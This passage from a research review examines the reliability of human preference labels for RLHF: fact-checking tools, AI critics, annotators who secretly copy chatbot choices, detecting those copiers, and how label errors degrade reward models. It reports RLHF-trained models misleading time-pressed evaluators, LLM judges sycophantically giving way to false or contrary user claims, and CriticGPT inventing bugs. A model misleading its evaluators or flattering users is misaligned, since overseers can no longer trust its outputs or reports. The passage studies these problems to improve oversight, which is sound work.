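They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at around 50%. When they withheld part of the story again but kept the other two changes, accuracy returned to near chance. Even then, they did not see the original sign of trouble, which was accuracy falling as the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but the choice of model or the reasoning step also affected the result.

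The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was true, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

The re-examination doesn't affect the finding that people under time pressure misjudge difficult answers. The evaluators had the story in front of them, and the answer key came from people without a time limit. The evaluators still accepted 41 to 47% of the wrong answers about stories from models that had not been through RLHF. These particular RLHF-trained models also still misled people more often than the models without RLHF did.

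It is now in doubt whether ordinary RLHF caused the increase. Developers would normally try to give the model and the reward model enough text to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the reported effects are much too large because the models lacked that text, but their evidence is incomplete. They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test whether fixing this changed the outcome. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

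### Putting the evidence on the screen

The most direct remedy is to show annotators the fact they need. In the 2026 paper *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators with science or engineering degrees compared two answers while the reference answer was on the screen. They put correctness first and considered length, fluency and formatting only if the answers were otherwise equal. They could also declare a tie or say that both answers were bad or impossible to judge.

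Showing annotators the source doesn't remove all disagreement. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators saw the relevant background with each pair and called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (margin of error 59 to 82%). An LLM judge supplied the correctness scores, so some of the 16 mismatches may be the judge's mistakes.

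Most user questions don't come with a reference answer, so whoever checks an answer has to search for evidence. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to use the web to check single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The workers checked about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At that pace, checking two ten-sentence answers would take about 48 minutes, far longer than the comparison times reported above.

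The researchers also built an AI system that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. They measured accuracy against labels from careful human raters.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |
| AI system, with crowdworkers judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
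| The same, with crowdworkers also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Each sentence received about five ratings. If workers made mistakes independently and all sentences were equally hard, a majority of five such workers would be right about 90% of the time. The lower figure of 80.6% suggests that many workers made the same mistakes on the same sentences.

The AI system was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was unsure about, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Dividing the work between people and AI therefore worked better than using either alone.

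Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the AI's work to show people on these hard sentences. Crowdworkers who saw only search results and quotations were more accurate where the AI's verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong, even though the screen warned them that the AI could be mistaken. This gain and loss roughly canceled out.

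In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and showing workers search results and quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. The researchers attribute the workers' improvement to practice. But workers in the later experiments, with and without help, rated about 13 sentences an hour, roughly half the original pace, so the extra time may also have helped.

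### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer can contain dozens of statements, and an annotator who finds one error still doesn't know how many others there are. Automatic fact-checkers deal with this by judging each statement separately. The best known is SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses a language model to

1. split the answer into single claims;
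2. rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title;
3. drop claims that are irrelevant to the question;
4. write Google searches for each claim, five by default;
5. decide whether the results support it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the fact-checkers SAFE, FActScore (an older one) and BAFE (their own) on 786 claims from AI-written biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each claim, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

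| Checker | Where it looks | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | Under 1 minute |
| SAFE | Google | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then Google if needed | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore checks claims against a single page, so it rejects true claims that the page doesn't mention. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it marked a correct statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because his page doesn't name the director. SAFE avoids this problem, but its repeated searches often return the same pages, and short excerpts from web pages can mislead the model that reads them. The times are for checking claims one after another, so running the checks in parallel would shorten them. At these prices, checking both answers in a pair costs about $1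 with SAFE and 13 cents with BAFE, less than the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for a human-labelled comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as answers get longer. In GPT-4o's biographies, 94.5% of claims were correct when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. An annotator who favors longer answers without checking them will therefore tend to choose answers with a larger share of false claims.

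A list of true and false claims isn't enough to decide which answer is better, because one false dose in a medical answer matters more than three wrong dates. Findeis and colleagues therefore passed the results of a SAFE-style check to an LLM judge, which made the final choice. On their pairs with planted errors, this raised the accuracy of a simply prompted GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, which included asking the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without any searching, and the fact-checker added only two points. The human annotators scored 77%.

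Findeis and colleagues also built checkers that run code to test programs and mathematics, and report that these tools help in many but not all cases. The search-based checker depends on a language model to read the search results correctly, so it can repeat a mistake from a convincing web page.

These tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so current checkers are probably more accurate, but an unaided crowdworker with three minutes is no more accurate than before. By 2026, some researchers had reversed the usual roles. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, an LLM judge scores correctness and people check a sample of its verdicts. Those people still need to recognize a wrong verdict, so the original difficulty remains on a smaller scale.

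### Experts and AI critics

Hiring experts helps when annotators lack the knowledge to judge a claim. A chemist might question the pressure in the Everest example without searching. But experts also need time, and an expert in one subject may be a novice in another. The graduate students who reviewed Arena votes had both education and several minutes per comparison, so their results don't show which of the two made the difference.

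Even experienced programmers miss bugs when they review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT to review AI-written code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals. They caught fewer deliberately planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that the OpenAI researchers had trained to find faults. The researchers think this is mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews and didn't know some of the specialized software libraries.

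To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew what was wrong, they could tell a critique that found the bug from one that only sounded knowledgeable. They agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug than when they did not. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

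McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

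The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and those answers were more likely to be faulty to begin with. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms, as the crowdworkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment accepted false verdicts. But even if a quarter of the accepted criticisms were wrong, 18% of the flagged answers would still have had a serious fault that the first annotator missed.

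CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. The researchers did not test whether a model trained on labels from contractors working with a critic gives better answers, and they warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

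## Annotators who let an AI do the work

Some annotators consult a chatbot on their own initiative and submit its output as their own work, whereas OpenAI gave contractors CriticGPT and knew which reviews drew on it. Estimates of undisclosed chatbot use range from 1% of submissions on one platform to 84% of workers on another, and most of the estimates are for written text. AI use is harder to detect in choices, because a click looks the same whether the annotator or a model made the decision. Comparing annotators with one another can reward those who copy the same model, since they agree almost perfectly.

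### The prompt, the choice and the reason

Annotators in a preference task can have an AI write the prompt, make the choice or write the reason for it. Some projects, such as Anthropic's in 2022, ask annotators to write prompts or hold conversations. An annotator who has a chatbot write the prompt can still read both replies and choose honestly. The label is then a human judgment about a request that no person made, and a dataset full of such prompts may leave out much of what users ask.

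The damage is greatest when the AI chooses between the replies and the dataset records its choice as a person's. An annotator can give a chatbot both replies, ask which is better and select the one it picks.

An annotator may also choose carefully and then have a chatbot write the two-sentence explanation the form requires, perhaps because they write slowly in English. That label is as good as any other, but the developer learns nothing about it from the explanation.

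Most studies of AI use by crowdworkers have looked for AI-written text, and their figures don't carry over directly to preference labels. A chatbot reduces several minutes of writing to seconds, whereas a careless annotator can choose an answer at random faster than they can consult a chatbot. This suggests that AI use is less common in preference labelling. But a chatbot also saves the minutes it takes to read and compare two long answers, and its use can't be detected from writing style when the annotator only selects an answer.

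### Early estimates from a writing task

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They got 46 different summaries from 44 workers. To find out which came from an AI, they trained a small language model to distinguish texts people had written before ChatGPT existed from summaries ChatGPT had produced from the same abstracts. It correctly classified 99% of texts it had not seen.

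The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) a probability above 50% of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. The study's estimate of 33 to 46% comes from these two shares. With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%.

The task page also logged keystrokes and pasting. The classifier didn't use these logs, so the researchers could check its results against them. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. They pasted another 13 that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, so the pasted text most plausibly came from a chatbot. The classifier flagged 10 of these 13 as AI-written.

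A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues moved the task to Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that 33 to 35% of summaries were AI-written when the instructions did not mention AI. They then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task to test whether asking workers not to use AI, or making it harder to use, would reduce its use.

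| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, combined with an obstacle to using it, cut estimated use by almost half. Neither measure worked as well alone, and the polite request had no clear effect. Of the 31 workers identified by the strictest tests, for example because their text contained leftovers from the ChatGPT page, only 11 admitted using it.

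The AI-written summaries were often good, and they kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. But they were also much more similar to one another, which matters more for preference data. If people are split over two answers and a third of them submit labels from the same model, the labels will not accurately reflect the split.

The journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, predicts that workers will use AI for multiple-choice questions too, if they don't already, because models keep getting better at such tasks and workers earn more by working faster.

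### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their records on the platform. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers used ChatGPT for help with 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions (1.0%) between December 2022 and February 2026, and the share did not rise over that period.

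The study also confirms that people consult AI about choices. Of the submissions with AI help, 53% (about 0.5% of all submissions) included help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer. In 55% of the submissions with AI help, ChatGPT supplied something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a preference.

Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This concentration matters for preference data because the crowds can be very small. About 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. If one of them had used a chatbot for every comparison, it would have produced roughly 4% of the dataset.

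Asking workers gives a much lower figure for how many have ever done this. In a separate survey, 11% told Sehgal and colleagues that they had used AI on a Prolific study, and 14% said so when the method concealed individual answers. About 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If those users behaved like the workers who shared their histories, at least 43% of the sample should have said yes. Concealment made little difference, so many may have forgotten a single use or not thought it counted.

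The 1% figure could understate or overstate how often annotators use AI. It covers only ChatGPT, and three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly, which should raise the rate. Most of the submissions were for ordinary research studies, and AI help was more common in longer and better-paid ones, so it could also be more common in a long comparison task.

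Suspected AI use also varies by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025. They suspected a worker of using AI if the worker admitted it or showed a telltale pattern of copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of the 50 workers on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

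| Source | Platform and period | Unit | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Written summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | Prolific, July 2023 | Written summaries | 28–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Workers answering a survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Workers answering a survey | 84% |
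| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Submissions of all kinds | 1% |

Workers who use AI to write their text may still make their own choices. The drone survey included a multiple-choice question to test whether people had read a paragraph. Three current chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the other workers. Xu and Malkin think some workers had a chatbot write their text, then clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. On a preference task, such workers would produce random labels and give well-written reasons for them.

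None of these studies isolates pairwise choices between AI answers, so the rate of hidden AI use in preference labelling remains unknown. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with about 3,000 online workers, comes closer because its tasks include data labelling. It randomly varies basic pay and bonuses, so it should show whether money changes how often people use AI.

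### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Professional workforces have the problem too. In September, the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which reports that several contractors lost work on OpenAI projects because they used AI. The article is based on internal documents and anonymous interviews with three contractors. According to one document, projects can involve more than 10,000 people.

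Two of the three contractors said that people had been fired for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI, telling Cox, "I just needed a little boost." They provided what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Another document gives instructions to contractors who review their colleagues' work. It bars them from using detection tools such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable, and from using AI in their own work, including Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue, and must not tell people what aroused suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work.

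Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting violations, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

These accounts show that some annotators on such projects secretly use AI and that companies act on it, but they don't show how common this secret use is. They also don't separate AI-made choices from AI-written comments. Most of the warning signs concern writing, so someone who copied a chatbot's choices but wrote their own comments might well go unnoticed.

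A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Suppose the others pick the better answer 80% of the time. The share of correct labels falls to 77% if a tenth of the annotators choose at random, and to 74% if a tenth pick the answer they think is worse.

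### Why agreement checks fail

Developers can at least catch a saboteur by comparing annotators' choices. Two careful annotators who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 68% of comparisons. Someone who chooses at random agrees with a careful annotator on 50%, and an equally skilled saboteur who picks the answer they think is worse agrees on only 32%.

Annotators who copy an AI can agree with each other more often than with careful annotators. Suppose their chatbot is right 75% of the time, slightly less often than a careful annotator, and gives everyone the same answer to a given comparison. A copier then agrees with a careful annotator on 65% of comparisons and with another copier on all of them.

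| Copiers among ten annotators | Careful annotator's average agreement with the rest | Copier's average agreement with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 65% |
| 2 | 67% | 69% |
| 4 | 67% | 77% |
| 6 | 66% | 84% |

If only one annotator copies an AI's labels, that person's agreement with the other annotators is slightly lower than everyone else's. If two do, they have the highest agreement. A developer who dismissed the annotators with the lowest agreement would then dismiss the careful ones first.

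Copying from a chatbot also makes majority votes less accurate. The majority vote of three careful annotators is right 90% of the time. If two of them copy the same chatbot, they always outvote the third, and accuracy drops to the chatbot's 75%.

Real chatbots don't always repeat themselves, and workers may use different ones, but this reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Preference labels have only two options, so any two wrong choices match, and the number of shared errors depends on how often models go wrong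 on the same pairs.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that different automated judges often make the same errors. The judges in that study agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, as the paper acknowledges.

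### Detecting AI-made choices

Workers' behavior on the page gives some clues that they used an AI. Xu and Malkin looked for workers who copied survey text out and pasted at least ten words of outside text back in. In a preference task, workers can enter a chatbot's choice without pasting anything, so only the copying remains to detect. Switching between browser tabs was a poor sign by itself, with many false alarms and many misses.

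Speed is also an ambiguous sign of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect data from crowds. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use in written answers, 28 had relied on unusually fast work to detect it. Yet the suspected AI users in the drone survey took longer than other workers, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, although that difference could be due to chance.

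Making AI harder to use can create other quality problems. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of workers of using AI, and 29% gave worthless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended questions. Researchers on Prolific approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 known cases in which the instructions had prohibited AI.

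When AI use is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the labels it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made labels and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of 1,000 labels come from an AI, it flags 9 of those and about 50 human labels, so roughly five out of six flags are wrong. If 80% come from an AI, about 99% of the flags are correct. Several flags against the same person are more convincing than one. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies, though their reason is that a few heavy users account for most of the AI help.

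Gold labels catch copiers only on items that their chatbot gets wrong. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a statistical method that needs no gold labels. It measures what an annotator's choices add to those of a language model:

1. The developer has a language model label the same comparisons.
2. The developer groups the comparisons by the model's choice.
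3. Within each group, the developer counts how often an annotator matches a colleague on the same comparison, and subtracts how often the annotator's choice matches the colleague's choice on a different comparison.

When the chatbot in the example above chose A, A is the better answer in 75% of comparisons, and careful annotators choose it in 65%. Two careful annotators agree on 68% of these comparisons, but their choices on two different comparisons match only 54.5% of the time. The score is the difference, 13.5 points, and it comes from the cases in which both people noticed that the chatbot was wrong. A copier always chooses A in this group, and so matches a careful annotator 65% of the time whether or not the comparisons are the same. Two copiers match 100% of the time in both cases, so a copier scores zero whether paired with a careful annotator or another copier.

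Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, each labeled by four people. They replaced some annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or almost always gave the most common label. The method scored an honest annotator above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple count of agreements and at most 70% for the other methods. In the worst tenth of trials, the older methods could fall to 45% or below, so they ranked cheats above honest people more often than not.

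The test was favorable in some respects. The cheats were simulated, and the researchers had to treat all the original annotators as honest. The method works best when the developer's model is the one workers are copying, because a different model leaves some of the copiers' shared choices unexplained. It also needs several labels per comparison, and many preference datasets have only one. An honest annotator whose preferences closely match the model's would also score near zero, so a low score justifies further investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

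### When a model is the better judge

Copying a chatbot matters less when its choices are better than the worker's own, as they sometimes are. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving major decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 model scored the assistants' answers against a list of faults, and 468 Prolific workers scored 900 of the answers the same way, with about five workers per answer.

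Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, but only 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others. So o3 was a much better stand-in for the average worker than another worker would have been.

That doesn't make o3 more correct. An individual's score contains random errors that averaging smooths out, so any consistent judge with roughly typical views should match the average better than most individuals do. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating crdowdworkers' judgments as ground truth on this subject. When they read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3 and suggested that the workers had lacked knowledge or time. The result also concerns scores for single answers, and it doesn't show whether o3 would beat the average of five workers.

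*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides similar evidence from text labelling in research. On both reliable and unreliable tasks, language models agreed with the original human coders about as closely as the coders agreed with each other. The 165 crowdworkers agreed with the coders less closely.

Openly showing annotators a model's labels can bias their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers who were given suggested labels for subjective texts worked no faster, but their labels moved towards the model's. Language models graded against those labels appeared more accurate than when graded against labels from unaided people.

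### Judges told they had chosen the other answer

Language models are unstable in their own way. After finding that most people overlook a swapped choice, Wu gave fifteen models a similar test on 200 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. Each model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then told it, for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A", when it had chosen B, and asked what made A stronger.

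Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. One model, DeepSeek-V3, first called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, but praised the same answer as focused and clear after the false statement.

In another version, the models first gave only a letter, without an explanation. Acceptance of false statements then rose significantly for four models, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models detect the contradiction only by comparing the statement with their earlier explanation, while others reread the answers.

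Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model gave way 91% of the time. Some of the models that accepted the false statement may therefore have been going along with the user rather than misremembering.

These figures matter more for annotators who consult a chatbot privately than for automatic labeling. An annotator who tells a chatbot which answer they prefer and asks for a second opinion is likely to hear that they are right, and may become more confident without having learned anything. The figures are not error rates for LLM judges, because a developer who collects labels automatically doesn't argue with the judge.

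### Why disclosure matters

An LLM judge that is used openly can do better than hurried crowdworkers when the task has clear criteria and the developer has checked the judge against careful human labels. The developer can choose the model, write its instructions, swap the order of the answers to test for bias, and send doubtful cases to people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for instance, names the models that produced its automatic labels, and its guideline for human annotators covers the use of language models.

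A developer can't do any of this with labels from an unknown chatbot that answered an unknown question. The developer also pays for human labels, which cost many times as much as synthetic ones. And if the aim was to learn what people like, the labels are no use even when the model is very accurate, because the annotator who used it never formed a preference.

Hidden AI labels also distort checks of how well openly AI-generated labels match human ones. If an LLM judge agrees with people on 70% of comparisons, but a fifth of the supposedly human labels are copies of that judge's choices, measured agreement rises to 76%, which overstates how often the judge agrees with people.

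Developers could ask annotators whether they used AI, but people who risk dismissal have little reason to be honest. After Xu and Malkin promised that the answer would not affect payment, 39% of Mechanical Turk workers in the standard survey said they had used AI. Nobody on Prolific said so, including the few whose copying and pasting suggested they had.

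## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Random errors in preference labels narrow the score gaps that a reward model learns, and systematic errors can make it score the worse answer higher. The usual check on a reward model, accuracy on held-out comparisons, reveals little of either problem. Developers can correct the training loss for random errors if they know the error rate, but this correction can make the model worse when errors depend on the content of the answers.

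### Random flips shrink the score gap

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a share e of labels, picked at random, record the opposite of the intended choice. A label for A then arises in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label is right, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two gives

P(A recorded) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

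If 90% of annotators prefer A and the flip rate is 20%, then 74% of the labels favor A (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05, and A still scores higher than B.

| Flip rate | Recorded share if 90% prefer A | Score gap | Recorded share if 60% prefer A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
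| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Wrong labels shrink wide reward gaps proportionally more than narrow ones. At a 20% flip rate, answer A's recorded share of preferences can't exceed 80% even if everyone prefers A, so the reward gap can't exceed 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. An answer that 90% of people prefer keeps about half of its reward gap over the alternative, but one that 99% prefer keeps less than a third.

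Flips also increase the number of labels needed to tell which of two similar answers people prefer. At a flip rate of e, it takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise with 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% of which differed from the error-free ones. The trend the researchers had found with error-free labels still held, though less tightly, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the errors.

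### Errors that lean one way

The calculation changes if mistakes go in only one direction. Say that a share a of the people who prefer A choose B anyway because it is longer, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Then

P(A recorded) = (1 − a)p

If 60% of people prefer A (p) and the bias makes 30% of them choose B instead (a), A gets 42% of the labels and loses, although only 18% of the labels are wrong. If 90% prefer A, the same bias leaves it with 63%, and it still wins. Close pairs therefore reverse first as the bias grows. Reversing the result takes a bias that affects 17% of A's supporters when 60% of people prefer A, and 44% when 90% do. As in the Everest example, collecting more labels only makes the wrong result more certain.

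The bias also spreads beyond the labelled pairs. If length explains many of the labels, the network can reduce its loss by scoring long answers higher on every subject, including subjects where annotators did not make this mistake.

### Wu's experiment with swapped labels

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in the Anthropic dataset. At each swap rate, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) three times.

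All of the reward models then scored the same 8,552 held-out pairs, whose labels Wu had not changed. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score. The reward margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the pairs.

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, it fell 17.4 points, to chance level. The reward margin shrank much faster. On a curve fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin halved with 16.3% of the labels swapped, and Gemma's with 32.6%.

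For pairs on which 60 to 90% of people agree, the flip formula predicts that the gap will halve at a flip rate between 19 and 25%. The gap halved below that range for one of the two reward models and above it for the other. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors. But these two models differ in design as well as size, and commercial reward models typically have at least 7 billion parameters.

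Randomly swapping labels made DeBERTa less confident but didn't teach it the opposite preferences, as expected with random errors. Its share of confident, correct predictions fell from 39% with no swaps to almost zero with half the labels swapped, while confident mistakes did not increase.

With 10% of the training labels swapped, DeBERTa preferred a different answer in 11.3% of the test pairs than it did after training on unswapped labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from training the network a second time rather than from the swaps.

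The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Wu compares the 0.16 with a figure of 0.39 at 50%, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation. By the measure that gave 0.16, the correlation at 50% was 0.15. The reward model could learn nothing from labels this noisy, but it still tended to rank longer answers higher.

The unswapped labels contained errors too. Wu estimates their flip rate at 10 to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, but that level of agreement is also compatible with a flip rate of 25% or more. If 15% of labels were already wrong, swapping another 16.3% at random brings the total error rate to about 26%, since some swaps correct an existing error.

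Other experiments found that reward models withstand moderate random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.804 on a standard test after researchers replaced 25% of its training labels with random ones, 0.757 after they replaced 50%, and 0.532, close to chance, after they replaced all of them. Replacing a label is milder than flipping it, because a random label is sometimes right. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance when half of its labels were flipped, as the formula predicts.

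### Flips on close pairs

Wu then swapped 30% of the labels again, this time choosing them by margin instead of at random. Swapping the pairs with the widest margins left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it in both reward models. DeBERTa's preference changed on 40% of test pairs after the narrow-margin swaps and on 23% after the wide-margin swaps. This is worrying because annotators are probably least reliable on narrow-margin pairs.

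The amount of damage done by reversing the labels on close pairs is also surprising. With the usual loss, a wrong label on a clear pair moves the scores much more than a wrong label on a close one, and models seem to learn little from close pairs anyway. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data, sorted the pairs by average margin, and trained new reward models on each tenth. Training on the lowest fifth, where the ten models favored the rejected answer, made a new model worse. Training on the next fifth, where margins were near zero, left its accuracy at about 50%.

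Wu attributes this to close pairs accounting for a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but the experiment doesn't test that directly. It also introduced more errors than ordinary labelling would, since Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, whereas annotators who guess would get about half of them right. Real mistakes on close pairs are therefore likely to do less harm than these reversals did.

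### Picking the best of many answers

Wu tested whether the damage affects the answers users would see by using the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels.

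Picking the top-scoring answer instead of a random one improved the average answer by 0.335 points on that scale when no labels were swapped. The benefit shrank as Wu swapped more labels and disappeared at 50%.

Every corrupted reward model still gave its picks higher scores as N increased. This happens with any scorer, even a random number generator, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who tracks only the reward model's scores will see them rise steadily even when the answers are not improving.

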